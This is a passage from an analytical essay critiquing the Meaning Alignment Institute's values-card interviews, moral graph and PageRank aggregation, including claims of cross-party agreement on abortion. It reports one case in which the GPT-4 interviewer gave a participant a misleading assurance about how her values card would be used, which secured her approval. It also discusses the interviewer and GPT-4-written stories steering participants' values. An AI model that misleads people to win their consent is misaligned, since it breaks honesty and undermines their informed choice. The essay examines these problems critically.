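- the consequences of failing to keep to them

The card keeps little of her story. It omits her fear, the Bible and her concern for other people, which were the most specific things she had mentioned. Her regret at not thinking through the outcome of her actions may have become a criterion about the consequences of disobeying one's religion. The model supplied the words "loyalty" and "blessing", which appear nowhere in the conversation before the card. The card is also nearly as vague as "tradition", the sort of one-word principle the team had criticized for giving a model too little guidance.

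The check for constitutive criteria was also weak. The closest the chatbot came was to ask whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she agreed. But greater confidence is a benefit of reading the Bible, so the question prompted her to give an instrumental reason, and her answer could not rule one out.

#### What she agreed to

She approved the card at first, with a condition: "As long as the person is a Christian." She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith would violate hers. The card's wording was "the user's religious beliefs", so it applied to Muslims and Buddhists too.

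The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". This time she said no, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot then asked whether the card was accurate for her own interactions with ChatGPT alone. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value and ended the interview. The transcript contains no revised card.

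The chatbot's explanation was misleading. It described a personalized assistant that would follow each user's own values, whereas the institute's stated goal was "one fine-tuned model" that would work across ideological groups and cultures. Everyone's cards went into a shared graph, and a model trained on that graph would pick a card to fit the situation in the conversation, regardless of who wrote it. Her card could therefore have guided a reply to a Muslim, a use she had objected to three times. She finally agreed because she was assured that this would not happen.

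Nothing in the paper indicates that the team scripted the assurance, and GPT-4 may have improvised it to end the interview. The practical harm was small because no model was using her card yet. But participants in a process meant to win the public's consent need an accurate description of it, and she received an inaccurate one while she was deciding whether to agree.

A better card would have been easy to write. The question concerned a Christian girl, so a card about helping a Christian user follow Christian teaching would have answered it and respected the participant's condition. The team avoided such narrow wording because it wanted cards that would apply to situations nobody had asked about. That justified proposing a broader card to the participant, but not submitting it after she refused.

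Klingefjord and colleagues regard the interview as a success. They write that it gathered her constitutive attentional policies and that the card was a "substantial reduction in ideology". The first claim is hard to reconcile with the card's inclusion of criteria she never mentioned. The second depends on what counts as ideology. The team's definition covers statements that aim to justify one social or political arrangement over another. Her belief that Jesus is the only way to God, which she defended repeatedly and which was left off the card, doesn't obviously fit that definition.

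In the finished graph, her card was in a branch on religion, where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". That value directs ChatGPT's attention to the user's personal relationship with their faith and to their conscience. The team does not report what she thought of it.

### Did the chatbot lead the witness?

The chatbot could steer people toward values they don't hold, a risk the team called "leading the witness." The "Religious Adherence" card is a mild example, because the participant was religious and the model only filled in the details.

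According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech*, the chatbot double-checks that it is not "incepting values in people's minds" or settling on a value that merely sounds good. The page cites no evidence of how well this check works. There is reason to doubt it, because GPT-4 both conducts the interview and judges it. If it misreads someone during the interview, it may well misread them again when it checks.

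Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values cards are hard to fake because people learn what to pay attention to by living by a value. A rousing speech can get someone to repeat a slogan, but it won't give them the criteria that belong on a card. This would be a strong safeguard if participants wrote their own criteria, but in the trial GPT-4 wrote them. It can produce plausible criteria for almost any value, whether or not the participant has lived by it.

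The remaining reply is that participants had the final say and were happy with the result. Those whose first messages were highly ideological were just as likely as others to report that their values expressed what they cared about. If the chatbot had been crudely converting people, we would expect the most committed to complain. The institute also claimed that people endorsed their cards even more than their earlier answers. But the survey question that Klingefjord and colleagues quote was only about whether the values participants submitted and voted for expressed what they care about, not how those values compared with their first answers. The institute also reported that 71% found the process clarifying, but people would probably say that whether the chatbot had helped them discover a value or talked them into one.

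#### Later experiments with AI interviewers

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) gives the worry some support. The researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. For one of the dilemmas, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers had told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend a decision or argue for a value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written passage restating the considerations in the dilemma. Everyone filled in part of a standard values questionnaire after each dilemma.

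The conversations shifted people's answers toward personal concerns, mainly achievement and power, and away from duties and concern for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale compared with the group that only read, a small to medium effect. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI.

A temporary shift of that size would hardly matter in ordinary life, but DFT recorded people's values at the end of a chat and asked them to judge other values a few minutes later, when the effect would be near its peak. Participants' opinions of the models also did not predict who had shifted. If the same is true of DFT, its satisfaction survey could easily have missed such shifts.

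The models in the experiment raised considerations about a stranger's problem, while DFT's chatbot mostly asked about the participant's own experiences, which should keep people closer to what they already believe. But DFT's chatbot also wrote the value down for them, which could have given it more influence. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that the chats made people's values more alike. That counts against the suspicion that talking to a chatbot makes people agree, though their groups of 50 were too small to rule it out.

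People's approval is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat casually with an AI companion for about a month, then had a model predict from the chats how each person would answer a values questionnaire. Compared with people's own answers, the model overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Even so, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. The researchers warned that a persuasive explanation can sway people whether or not it is accurate, and they treated participants' judgments as evidence only of how the AI seemed to them.

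The same caution applies to DFT's 95%. The study was small, and DFT had the advantage of asking people about their values directly and letting them correct the answer. But the direction of the error is worrying for a project whose results are meant to include the values of religious and traditional participants.

A card should also give a model some information about how the card's author would want a hard case decided. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested a related ability. An AI interviewed people for an hour, and the researchers gave the transcripts to a model to predict those people's answers to value-laden dilemmas. It did no better than a model given no information about them. The transcripts did help the model guess their personality type, and the researchers conclude that interviews meant to predict decisions should be designed and tested for that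 purpose.

DFT's design partly follows that advice, because its chatbot asks about choices and ties each card to a particular question, but it lacks the testing. The Meaning Alignment Institute postponed a plan to generate ChatGPT replies from the cards and ask participants whether these expressed their values as they had meant them. This would have tested fidelity much better than asking whether a card felt right. Someone who approves of "Religious Adherence" on paper might object when she saw it applied to a Buddhist.

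Another useful test would be to have similar groups of people answer the same question with different interviewers, such as GPT-4, another model, or a human trained in Edelman's method. If all the groups produced much the same cards, the values probably came from the participants. The LessWrong commenter asked whether the team had data on how sensible changes to the process affect the results, but Klingefjord and colleagues report no comparison of interviewers. The institute pointed out that outsiders could audit the step from chat to card, and one can learn a lot from even a single case, such as the "Religious Adherence" transcript.

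### Who finds the interview easy?

The team's other two worries, about cultural differences and the demands of introspection, were both about fairness.

The trial could not show whether the method works equally well across cultures, because all the participants were American. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that it might work differently in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. A later trial would need to examine the cards as well as who finishes, since a model could write fluent cards for everyone and still distort some groups' values more than others'. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) uses a design that would suit this. The study had language models summarize people's life stories and list their core values, sometimes with their race and gender stated in the prompt, and compared the summaries with the original interviews for each group.

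The results on introspection were more encouraging, since almost everyone reached a card. The four lines of questioning gave people several ways to identify their values. Someone who can't analyze their own motives may still be able to describe a grandmother they admire. The institute also reported that the process worked across age, gender and political affiliation.

The team had not yet broken its results down by income, however, and neither its report nor the paper compares participants by education, which is probably more relevant to this worry. A reflective participant can give the chatbot precise criteria and reject a draft that misses the point. Someone who gives short answers leaves more for the model to fill in and may accept the first card that sounds agreeable. Both cards count toward the 97%, but the second may reflect GPT-4's values more than the participant's. The team could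 check this by having readers use the existing transcripts to mark which criteria on each card the participant mentioned.

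## How did participants' judgments become a moral graph?

Values cards alone can't guide a model, because several may apply to the same question and lead to different answers. The team therefore asked participants how the values related to one another and drew the results as a network, the moral graph. Each node is a values card, and each arrow points from one value to another that participants considered wiser in some context. Klingefjord and colleagues think of the graph as an alternative to a constitution, which typically lists principles without specifying which should take priority when two conflict. The arrows are meant to supply that information.

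### The plan of August 2023

*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* defined the graph using a set of users U, a set of prompts P, and a set of considerations C, which are the values on the cards. Two kinds of judgment connect them:

- A *vote* (the set V) means that a user thinks a consideration applies when responding to a prompt.
- A *wisdom edge* (the set E) means that a user thinks one consideration, c₁, is more comprehensive than another, c₀, for that prompt, so that a model which considers c₁ can ignore c₀.

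When a new prompt arrived, a function would pick out the part of the graph for morally similar prompts. An aggregation function, written Γ, would then return the wisest considerations in that part. Edelman and Klingefjord expected existing models to be good at recognizing moral similarity and regarded Γ as the hard part.

A cautious Γ would count only the cards people wrote, the cards they selected as wise, and the cards they called more comprehensive. The authors thought there was a good case for counting indirect support too. Suppose Alice decides that Betty's consideration is more comprehensive than her own, and Betty decides that Carla's is more comprehensive than hers. The authors proposed counting Alice as a supporter of Carla's consideration as well, because Alice has in effect said that Betty is wise about this matter, and Betty "ought to know" whether Carla's consideration improves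 on hers.

People reason this way when they trust a good doctor's choice of specialist. But Alice endorsed Betty's card, which doesn't mean she trusts Betty's judgment. Suppose Alice's card is about honesty, Betty's balances honesty with tact, and Carla's is about sparing people any truth they can't use. Betty may see Carla's card as a further improvement, while Alice may reject it because she feels it abandons what she cared about.

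The authors thought the inference was especially fair when the graph had no loops, because people would then roughly agree on which values are wiser. The chain from Alice's card to Carla's has no loop, so that condition doesn't help Alice.

Edelman and Klingefjord included a setting, h, that would limit how far Γ followed such chains. With a low h, the model would stay close to what people had chosen themselves, and with a high h it could adopt values that few of them had considered. They saw a possible trade-off between democratic legitimacy and wisdom, and suggested a conservative h as a partial answer to doubts about legitimacy.

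The team wanted a higher setting because useful knowledge is often rare. A doctor with an exceptional bedside manner, for example, may have the best ideas about advising patients. Few other people would have written that doctor's card, but they may recognize its value once they read it. The team wasn't certain this would happen often but hoped the data would show that it did.

### The definition of 2024

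Klingefjord and colleagues define the finished graph as G = (S, C, U, V, E). Some of the letters now have different meanings:

- S is the set of scenarios, which are situations where it is unclear how a model should behave. The trial used three questions to ChatGPT, but a scenario could also be a point in a long conversation or a request from another piece of software.
- C is the set of contexts, such as "When advising someone in distress".
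- U is the set of users, meaning the participants.
- V is the set of values, after the software has merged the duplicates.
- E is the set of edges, each of which means that a user thinks one value is wiser than another in a particular context.

Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), the paper's name for the whole process, takes scenarios and users as its input and produces the other three sets.

Adding contexts was the most useful change. The August plan tied each judgment to a whole prompt, while the trial tied it to a short phrase that a language model had extracted from the scenario and that participants saw when they voted. A judgment about distress from the abortion question could then also apply to a distressed parent. Contexts also let people be more exact. Someone can prefer curiosity to discipline when a child lacks motivation and still want discipline when the child is in danger.

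The definition no longer included the votes. Participants still chose wise values from a screen of six cards, and the team used their choices to test whether a value collected for one scenario would suit another. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalize. But the software had filled the screen with the cards closest to the participant's own value, drawn from a pool of popular and recent ones. The cards from other scenarios had therefore already been selected for relevance, so we can't tell from this result how an ordinary card about parenting would do on the abortion question.

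The paper is inconsistent about what an edge is. In the formal definition, an edge is one user's opinion, but in the description of the process, it exists only if a majority agrees. A graph that shows only majority opinions hides disagreement that a graph of individual opinions would preserve. Below, a "judgment" is one participant's answer, and an "arrow" is what the team drew after counting the answers.

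### A story about discipline and curiosity

The team needed participants to call a value "wiser" when someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old value in that context. Klingefjord and colleagues found this judgment difficult to ask for, since people could easily pick the value they liked better instead. They report that participants managed it when they read a story about a person who had moved from one value to the other.

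GPT-4 wrote the stories in the background while the trial was running. A prompt first grouped values that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. For a pair of values from the same group, the model then answered a series of questions:

1. What meaningful thing are both values really about?
2. Now that this is clear, what does the person understand better about the first value?
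3. How does each relevant attentional policy on the old card change under the new value?

It turned the answers into a short first-person story.

The paper's example comes from the scenario about a 10-year-old who won't do his homework, in the context "When motivation is an issue". One card, "Inspiring Discipline", has ChatGPT look for role models, strategies for instilling discipline, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. The other, "Igniting Curiosity", is about moments when someone's eyes light up and chances to guide them toward their passions. In GPT-4's account, the point of discipline had been to foster achievement and personal growth, and curiosity could be a more powerful way to foster them.

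In the story, the narrator used to believe in routines and role models but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a casual conversation with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, and the narrator concluded that curiosity can bring growth in a "more enjoyable and sustainable way". Participants saw the two cards alongside the story and agreed that the narrator had become wiser.

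The team distinguished such a gain in wisdom from a "shift in focus", in which a person starts to care about something else. Participants judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment to be wiser than the other, which the team attributed to the lack of an obvious value that balances the two. The team also wanted to avoid arrows that merely led toward more general values. It expected the cards in a story to be about equally detailed, because the same interview process had produced them all.

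The example shows how much GPT-4 decided before anyone voted. The discipline card mentions a sense of achievement, so GPT-4 had some basis for its answer about the shared purpose. But a parent may value discipline because children have to learn to do dull things that other people depend on. Curiosity is a poor substitute for learning that, and a story that starts from achievement leaves out this reason for discipline. The story also replaces a boy who won't do his homework with an adult who has found a hobby, and nobody in it has a tedious task to finish.

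The question was also easier to satisfy than the definition. A person can become wiser by discovering curiosity and still need discipline on some evenings. A participant who saw it that way could reasonably answer yes, and the graph would count the answer as support for dropping discipline in that context. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the stories make people more likely to mean "wiser" in the intended way but do not guarantee it.

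#### Who judged which pair?

The software chose three stories for each participant that were close in theme to the participant's own value, so people tended to judge subjects they had just been thinking about. This probably made their answers better informed, but it also means that "a majority of participants" was a majority of the people who saw a given story. For example, an arrow between two religious values might mainly reflect the judgments of religious participants.

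Under the August plan, participants would have compared another value with their own, so Betty would have judged whether Carla's card improved on hers. In the trial, they judged a fictional person's move between two values, either of which might have come from a stranger. This weakens the case for following chains, because the person who says Carla's card is wiser than Betty's no longer has to be Betty or anyone else who holds Betty's value.

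### When did the team draw an arrow?

The team's two accounts of the trial give different rules for making an arrow. In October 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute wrote that participants could answer that the change was a gain in wisdom, that it was a loss, that the two values were unrelated or parallel concerns, or that they were unsure. It said it checked three things before making an arrow but described only two. It dropped the arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers had high entropy, meaning they were widely spread.

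In the 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues list three answers: yes, no and not sure. Their rule requires a majority to agree that one value is wiser, and they don't mention entropy.

Entropy is easy to calculate. For each answer, take the share p of participants who gave it, multiply p by the base-2 logarithm of p, add up the results and reverse the sign. The total is 0 bits if everyone gives the same answer and 2 bits if people divide evenly among four answers. Here are three invented results, each with 20 participants:

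| Result | Wiser | Less wise | Unrelated | Unsure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear agreement | 16 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.02 bits |
| Scattered answers | 11 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.62 bits |
| Two camps | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 bits |

All three have a majority for "wiser", so each would produce an arrow under the paper's rule. The October rules are stricter. With an entropy cutoff of 1.5 bits, for example, the scattered answers would fail. The two camps would pass the entropy test more easily than the clear agreement does, because everyone chose one of only two answers. But they would fail the direction test, because 40% of participants thought the change was a loss.

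The answer options matter for the same reason. Someone who answers no under the paper's version may think the person became less wise, or may think the two values are unrelated. The team could tell these apart only if other participants judged a story in the opposite direction. The institute referred readers to its published code for the detailed rules, and neither written account gives a number for a "substantial minority" or for high entropy.

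The number of judgments behind each arrow also matters. Five hundred people judging three stories each would give about 1,500 judgments. The final graph had 100 arrows, so the average arrow had at most 15 judgments, and fewer after excluding those about pairs that never qualified. If only 40% of Americans would say that a certain change made someone wiser, a random group of 15 would still have a majority saying so about one time in five. The stricter October rules would remove some of the arrows that arose by chance, but with so few judgments they would also remove some sound ones.

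### How PageRank chose the winning values

To find the wisest value in each context, the team used PageRank, an algorithm devised to rank web pages. PageRank treats a link as a recommendation, which counts for more if the linking page is itself highly recommended. In the moral graph, an arrow passes support from a less wise value to a wiser one.

One can picture a reader who wanders around the graph. At each step, the reader follows a random arrow out of the current value with probability d, called the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a value chosen at random from the whole graph. A value's score is the share of time the reader spends there. If the graph has N values, the score of a value v is:

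score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × (the sum, over every value u with an arrow to v, of score(u) divided by the number of arrows leaving u)

A value with no outgoing arrow needs a special rule, and a common one spreads its score evenly over all the values.

In an invented graph of five values, P, R and S each point to Q, and Q points to T. With a damping factor of 0.85, P, R and S each score about 0.09, Q scores about 0.34 and T scores about 0.38. Although Q has three incoming arrows and T has only one, T scores higher because it receives most of Q's score.

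#### What following the chain can gain

Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to hiring for an unusual job. If everyone voted for a candidate, the result would favor someone well known. If everyone instead named the best person they knew, and the employer followed the referrals from one person to the next, it might find someone excellent whom few people had heard of. Similarly, a value can win in the graph even if most participants never wrote, selected or even saw it.

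The team tested this on the abortion question, counting women who had had or considered an abortion as experts. A language model found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned such an experience. These conversations produced 20 distinct values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in about 13 of the conversations (22%). As the team added judgments from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

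The team hoped for this result, and it illustrates well how the two rankings can differ, but it is weaker evidence that the graph finds expertise. The result concerns one value, and the experts disagreed, since their conversations yielded 19 others. The woman behind the "Religious Adherence" card arguably had relevant experience too, and her value lost in its branch. A more convincing test would define the experts in advance and check whether their values tended to rise further than everyone else's.

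#### What it can get wrong

One arrow can determine which value ranks first. Removing the arrow from Q to T in the invented graph raises Q's score to 0.47 and drops T from first place to a tie for last at 0.13. An arrow based on a dozen or so judgments can therefore redirect the support of everyone who contributed to Q.

The damping factor limits this power, much as h would have done in the August plan. In the invented graph, T beats Q only if the damping factor is above two thirds. At 0.85, a single arrow from Q puts T ahead only if six or fewer values like P point to Q. The choice of damping factor therefore determines how many direct endorsements one further step can outweigh. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report the damping factor they used, or whether arrows with more votes carried more weight.

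PageRank can also choose a value even when participants judged others wiser. Suppose the graph gains a sixth value, U, and participants judge both T and U wiser than Q. PageRank then splits Q's support between T and U. With the same damping factor, Q scores about 0.31 while T and U score about 0.22 each, so Q wins even though everyone who compared it with T or U preferred the other value. Changing the damping factor would not change this order.

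This resembles an election in which two similar candidates split the vote. It also resembles a violation of Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on people's preferences between them, because here the ranking of Q and T depends on whether U exists. The graph contains more information than a ballot, but PageRank doesn't always use that information well.

The team could instead have chosen the values with no arrows leading out of them, since nobody had found anything wiser. T and U would then tie for first. But a single mistaken arrow would matter even more under that rule, because it could eliminate the most widely supported value in the graph. It would be safer to rank the values under several rules and damping factors and have people review any context where the winner changed.

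#### Do people accept the whole chain?

All of this assumes that Alice would accept Carla's value. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the assumption seems to hold for at least one "step". Their evidence comes from a question they asked participants after the trial. They showed each person their own value with two neighbors from the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value was in a fair position. An appendix describes the 89% differently, as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The second description is a stronger claim, because someone can think their value's position is fair without preferring the value above it.

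A comparison with the nearest neighbor tests only the move from Alice to Betty. To test the chain, the team could have shown its existing participants a value two or three arrows away from their own and asked whether it still covered what they cared about. If agreement fell from 89% to 60% over three steps, that would be a reason to lower the damping factor.

### Could a good story win the vote?

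Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write the stories to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom, then counted people's agreement as evidence that it was one. This gave GPT-4 influence over the arrows as well as the cards. They call susceptibility to the model's biases an "obvious drawback" of the method and write that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people.

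In the discipline story, the old value leaves the narrator exhausted and the new one leads to hours of enjoyment. One could just as easily write the opposite story, in which a narrator chases every new enthusiasm, finishes nothing, and discovers through daily practice that discipline makes a passion rewarding. Many readers would probably say that this person had become wiser too. If so, the direction of the arrow between the two values would depend on which story the software showed.

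The model could influence the graph even without writing anything misleading, because it also chose which values participants compared. If it never paired a value with a wiser-looking alternative, participants could not choose the alternative over it, and a value that was never paired with any other could not gain support. Values added late in the trial also had less time to appear in a story.

The team defends the method by arguing that the stories partly serve the purpose of deliberation. People who meet to discuss a question hear each other's reasons, and a story gives a participant a reason for preferring one value to another. In the survey after the trial, 70.3% of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. If participants had compared two cards without a story, they might also have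 voted for whichever title they liked.

In a discussion, someone who still believes in discipline can reply. DFT participants instead read stories that GPT-4 had made up, each making the case for one side. What they learned about other people's values from these stories was partly GPT-4's guess at why someone might change their mind.

Recent research gives reason to take the risk seriously, though it doesn't measure the effect of stories like these. In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, chatbots shifted people's questionnaire answers despite having instructions not to argue for any value. GPT-4 had nearly the opposite instruction when it wrote DFT's stories. But a paragraph of text may affect people less than ten minutes of conversation, and the experiment can't show whether it does, because its comparison text favored neither side. Yun and colleagues' warning about persuasive but inaccurate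 explanations also applies to transition stories.

The result for curiosity and family life suggests that participants did not approve of everything, which is some evidence that they were judging the values and not just the prose. To know how discerning they were, the team would have needed to include stories that participants should have rejected. It could have given half the participants the discipline story and the other half an equally polished story in reverse. If 80% approved of the move to curiosity and 30% approved of the move back, their approval would have depended mostly on the values. If 75% approved of the move back, it would mean that people mostly liked a story about personal growth. Another group could have judged the cards without a story.

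The Meaning Alignment Institute set a similar standard for a more ambitious use of the graph. It hoped that an AI more capable than people could someday propose new values and arrows for humans to check. One of its conditions was that moral reasoning must be hard to fake, so that the AI cannot produce an argument that "sounds good" for any transition. The trial showed that people can answer questions about claimed gains in wisdom, and that their answers are often similar. The institute went further and wrote that the trial had shown people can assess such gains, even outside their own experience. The reversed stories would have tested whether GPT-4 could already have won participants' approval for an arbitrary transition.

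Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' conversations. This would help, because a real story shows that at least one person made the change and still thinks it was a good one. But people change their minds in both directions. The woman behind "Religious Adherence" had turned away from a pro-choice view, and other participants could presumably have described the opposite change. Someone would still have to decide which stories to show, and a fair process would need to include stories of both kinds of change.

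## Did people across the political divide agree?

In October 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute announced that Republicans and Democrats had come to agree on the values ChatGPT should use when asked for advice about abortion, even though they disagreed about abortion itself. This was the trial's most important political claim, because a company with customers in both parties needs standards that both can accept. The votes show a lot of agreement but give much less evidence about whether it crossed party lines. The process had also removed many disagreements before anyone voted.

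### Five hundred people and three questions

The team recruited about 500 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. The team did not report matching it on religion, which probably affects how people answer a question about a Christian girl and abortion. The median participant finished the online session in 15 minutes.

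According to *OpenAI x DFT Early Results*, a pre-release version of the institute's report, participants could choose which of three questions to discuss:

- Abortion: a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
- Parenting: a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old son behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer.
- Weapons: someone asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used, meaning the people who stormed the US Capitol in 2021.

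Klingefjord and colleagues describe all three questions as intentionally divisive, but some test political agreement better than others. Parents in every party argue about discipline. The weapons question has a factual answer, although the parties dispute how to describe that day. Abortion is the clearest test, so it matters how many people addressed it.

Neither account of the trial says how many participants chose to discuss abortion, either in total or from each party. Presumably at least 60 did, because the team found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered one. Letting people choose their question also weakens the sample. The 500 participants matched the country, but the Republicans who chose abortion may have differed from those who preferred to talk about homework. If people with the strongest views were especially likely to avoid the subject, or to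 choose it, the results for that question would not represent either party. Assigning the questions at random would have prevented this.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

### How often did participants disagree?

The team published two sets of figures on disagreement:

| | October 2023 report | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Possible arrows with enough votes to consider | 71 | not stated |
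| Arrows in the finished graph | at most 69 | 100 |
| Left out because of conflict | 2 (2.8%) | about 4% |
| Loops | left out | one small cycle, ignored in the ranking |

A cycle is a loop of arrows in which each value counts as wiser than the one before, so none ranks as the wisest.

The figures don't match, and 71 possible arrows can't produce 100. The team may have changed how it counted. In October, one arrow could cover a set of contexts, whereas Klingefjord and colleagues define each arrow by two values and a single context. A pair of values that participants compared in two contexts would then count twice, which could turn 69 arrows into 100. Counting this way could also raise the number of omissions to four out of 104, or 3.8%. But the team didn't give this explanation or say whether its 4% includes the cycle, so nobody can reconcile the figures from the two written accounts alone.

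Both percentages are small, and the difference between them matters less than the pairs of values they leave out. Eighty-five values make 3,570 possible pairs, so the 71 possible arrows covered at most 2% of them. Many of the other pairs would have been pointless to compare because they came from different questions. But GPT-4 looked for values that could plausibly be better and worse versions of each other, which excludes some of the most contentious pairs. A value about protecting unborn life and a value about a woman's independence are not obviously versions of each other, so participants were unlikely to be asked which was wiser.

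The October figure also counts only arrows whose direction participants disputed. The Meaning Alignment Institute had a separate rule for dropping arrows when answers were too widely spread, but did not report how many failed it. If 20 had failed, participants would have lacked clear agreement on 22 of the 71 comparisons (31%), and the institute could still have truthfully reported that they disputed the direction of only two.

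Finding just one cycle is weak evidence of agreement, because a graph this sparse would have few cycles even if its arrows pointed at random. If each arrow joins a different pair of values, a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows must contain at least 16 rings, ignoring which way the arrows point. A ring is a cycle only if all its arrows point the same way around. With random directions, a ring of three arrows would be a cycle one time in four, and a ring of five one time in 16. Sixteen rings of those sizes would therefore include between one and four cycles on average. The real graph may have more rings or longer ones, so this is only a rough estimate.

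The low number of disputed directions is better evidence. People who judged the same story rarely disagreed about whether its narrator had become wiser. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make the change look wise, which probably explains some of the agreement, but participants were free to say it wasn't, and few did.

### A Republican, a Democrat and a third value

The Meaning Alignment Institute said that in many instances, Republicans and Democrats who had voted for different values agreed on a third value that they considered wiser than either. This is more specific than a claim of overall agreement, since a sample can agree overall while its Republicans and Democrats do not.

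To confirm this, it searched its data for cases where a Republican had voted for value A and a Democrat for value B, and both then judged value C wiser than the value they had voted for. In an invented example, the Republican might start from a card about guidance from one's elders and the Democrat from one about independent choice. Both might then prefer a card about helping the girl talk to experienced people before she decides for herself.

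The team designed the moral graph to find such values, and a high rate would be impressive. But the institute's report doesn't give the number of cases the search found, or their share of the cases in which a Republican and a Democrat started from different values.

A raw count would not be much better, since a few popular values could produce many cases. Suppose five Republicans judged C wiser than A and five Democrats judged C wiser than B. Matching each Republican with each Democrat gives 25 cases, all from two arrows. The search also looked only for successes, so it would have found a Republican and a Democrat who both accepted C, but not a Republican who rejected it. And A and B didn't have to conflict. If one was about patience and the other about honesty, the two people had no disagreement to overcome.

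The rule for drawing arrows in the moral graph doesn't guarantee agreement between Democrats and Republicans. Tools such as pol.is and Community Notes use "bridging" calculations, which favor statements supported by people who usually disagree. The institute considered these unnecessary because it saw the moral graph as already a bridging result. It chose arrows with little overall disagreement and gave no extra weight to agreement between parties. Suppose ten Democrats and five Republicans judge a story. All the Democrats say the narrator became wiser, and all the Republicans say the narrator became less wise. The majority rule in the 2024 paper would produce an arrow. The stricter October rule would probably drop it, because a third of the participants thought the arrow should point the other way.

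The team could have settled the matter by reporting each party's approval of the winning values in each scenario. Party breakdowns for individual arrows would be unreliable, since the average arrow had at most 15 judgments, perhaps only five from each party. Combining the judgments for a whole scenario would give a usable number.

#### What they agreed about

The Meaning Alignment Institute gave examples of the agreement it found. On abortion, participants thought it wiser to help someone engage with her confusion about a choice than to help her follow her intuition. They also thought it was better to help people find mentors or explore the options than to present different opinions as a bulleted list, as ChatGPT tended to do, and better still to help them think critically about the perspectives.

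People on both sides of the abortion debate could accept all of this without giving anything up, because it concerns how ChatGPT should conduct the conversation. Their agreement is still useful, because a company has to decide how its chatbot will talk to the girl, and instructing it to be neutral doesn't settle whether it should list opinions, ask questions or suggest that she talk to someone. But these agreements leave open whether the chatbot should tell her that abortion is wrong, which was the first thing the "Religious Adherence" participant wanted it to do.

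Two criteria that participants gave show how people across the divide can agree and where they may still disagree. One, which Klingefjord and colleagues associate with left-wing positions on abortion, is whether the model can encourage the girl to make her own choice "without imposing any other agenda". The other, which they associate with right-wing positions, is whether it can help her find people with more wisdom and experience. A single reply can easily do both. But a model that must not impose any other agenda can't tell her that God forbids abortion, so a religious conservative could reasonably see the first criterion as a gentler wording of the pro-choice position.

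The institute also wrote that Republicans and Democrats "surface slightly different values" when they talk to the chatbot. If the differences were already slight at that point, much of the convergence happened during the interview, before participants compared any values. How the chatbot turned opinions into cards may therefore explain more of the agreement than the graph does.

### Did experience count for more than popularity?

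The team also hoped that the graph would recognize people with relevant experience, whatever their politics. Women who had had or considered an abortion most often gave the value "Informed Autonomy". The team's evidence was that this value rose under PageRank but not in a count of direct votes.

This shows that the graph finds expertise only if "Informed Autonomy" is something that experienced women knew and others tended to miss. The experienced women gave that value in 22% of conversations, but Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how often everyone else did. If everyone else gave it as often, it was simply a common value, and its rise would have nothing to do with experience. In their abstract, they claim that the process "often" brings expert values to the top, but the test they describe follows only this value.

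The two sides may also disagree about whose experience is relevant. Women who have faced a decision about abortion are an obvious choice, but in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, Edelman and Klingefjord suggested that counselors and clergy might have especially good values for comforting or guiding a troubled child. They also expected good values from people whom institutions had failed, such as those without bank accounts or insurance. An opponent of abortion might want to know whether the values of pastors who had counseled pregnant women rose in the graph. The claim about expertise would be much stronger if the values of several such groups rose, including groups that each side trusts.

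The winning value, "Informed Autonomy," has a title that sounds closer to the pro-choice side, and the team does not report how Republicans judged it. This was the trial's best opportunity to connect the two claims, because if Republicans had also judged the value wiser than the ones they started from, the result would have been evidence for both expertise and agreement between the parties.

### Did the values apply to other questions?

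A model has to answer far more than three questions, so the team wanted values that people would also find wise on other questions. As evidence that they had found such values, Klingefjord and colleagues reported that participants chose cards from the other two questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% against 38.2%).

The result is less surprising because the software had picked cards that resembled each participant's own value. The near-identical percentages are also less precise than they look. With 500 people and six cards each, there were about 3,000 choices, so even if half the cards came from other questions, chance could easily hide a real difference of about three percentage points.

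Vague cards would produce the same result. A card about helping the user think clearly would suit the pregnant girl, the frustrated parent and the person asking about weapons, but it would give the model very little guidance in any of those conversations. The team wanted its values to be both detailed and widely applicable, and a test that measures only how widely they apply favors cards that lack detail.

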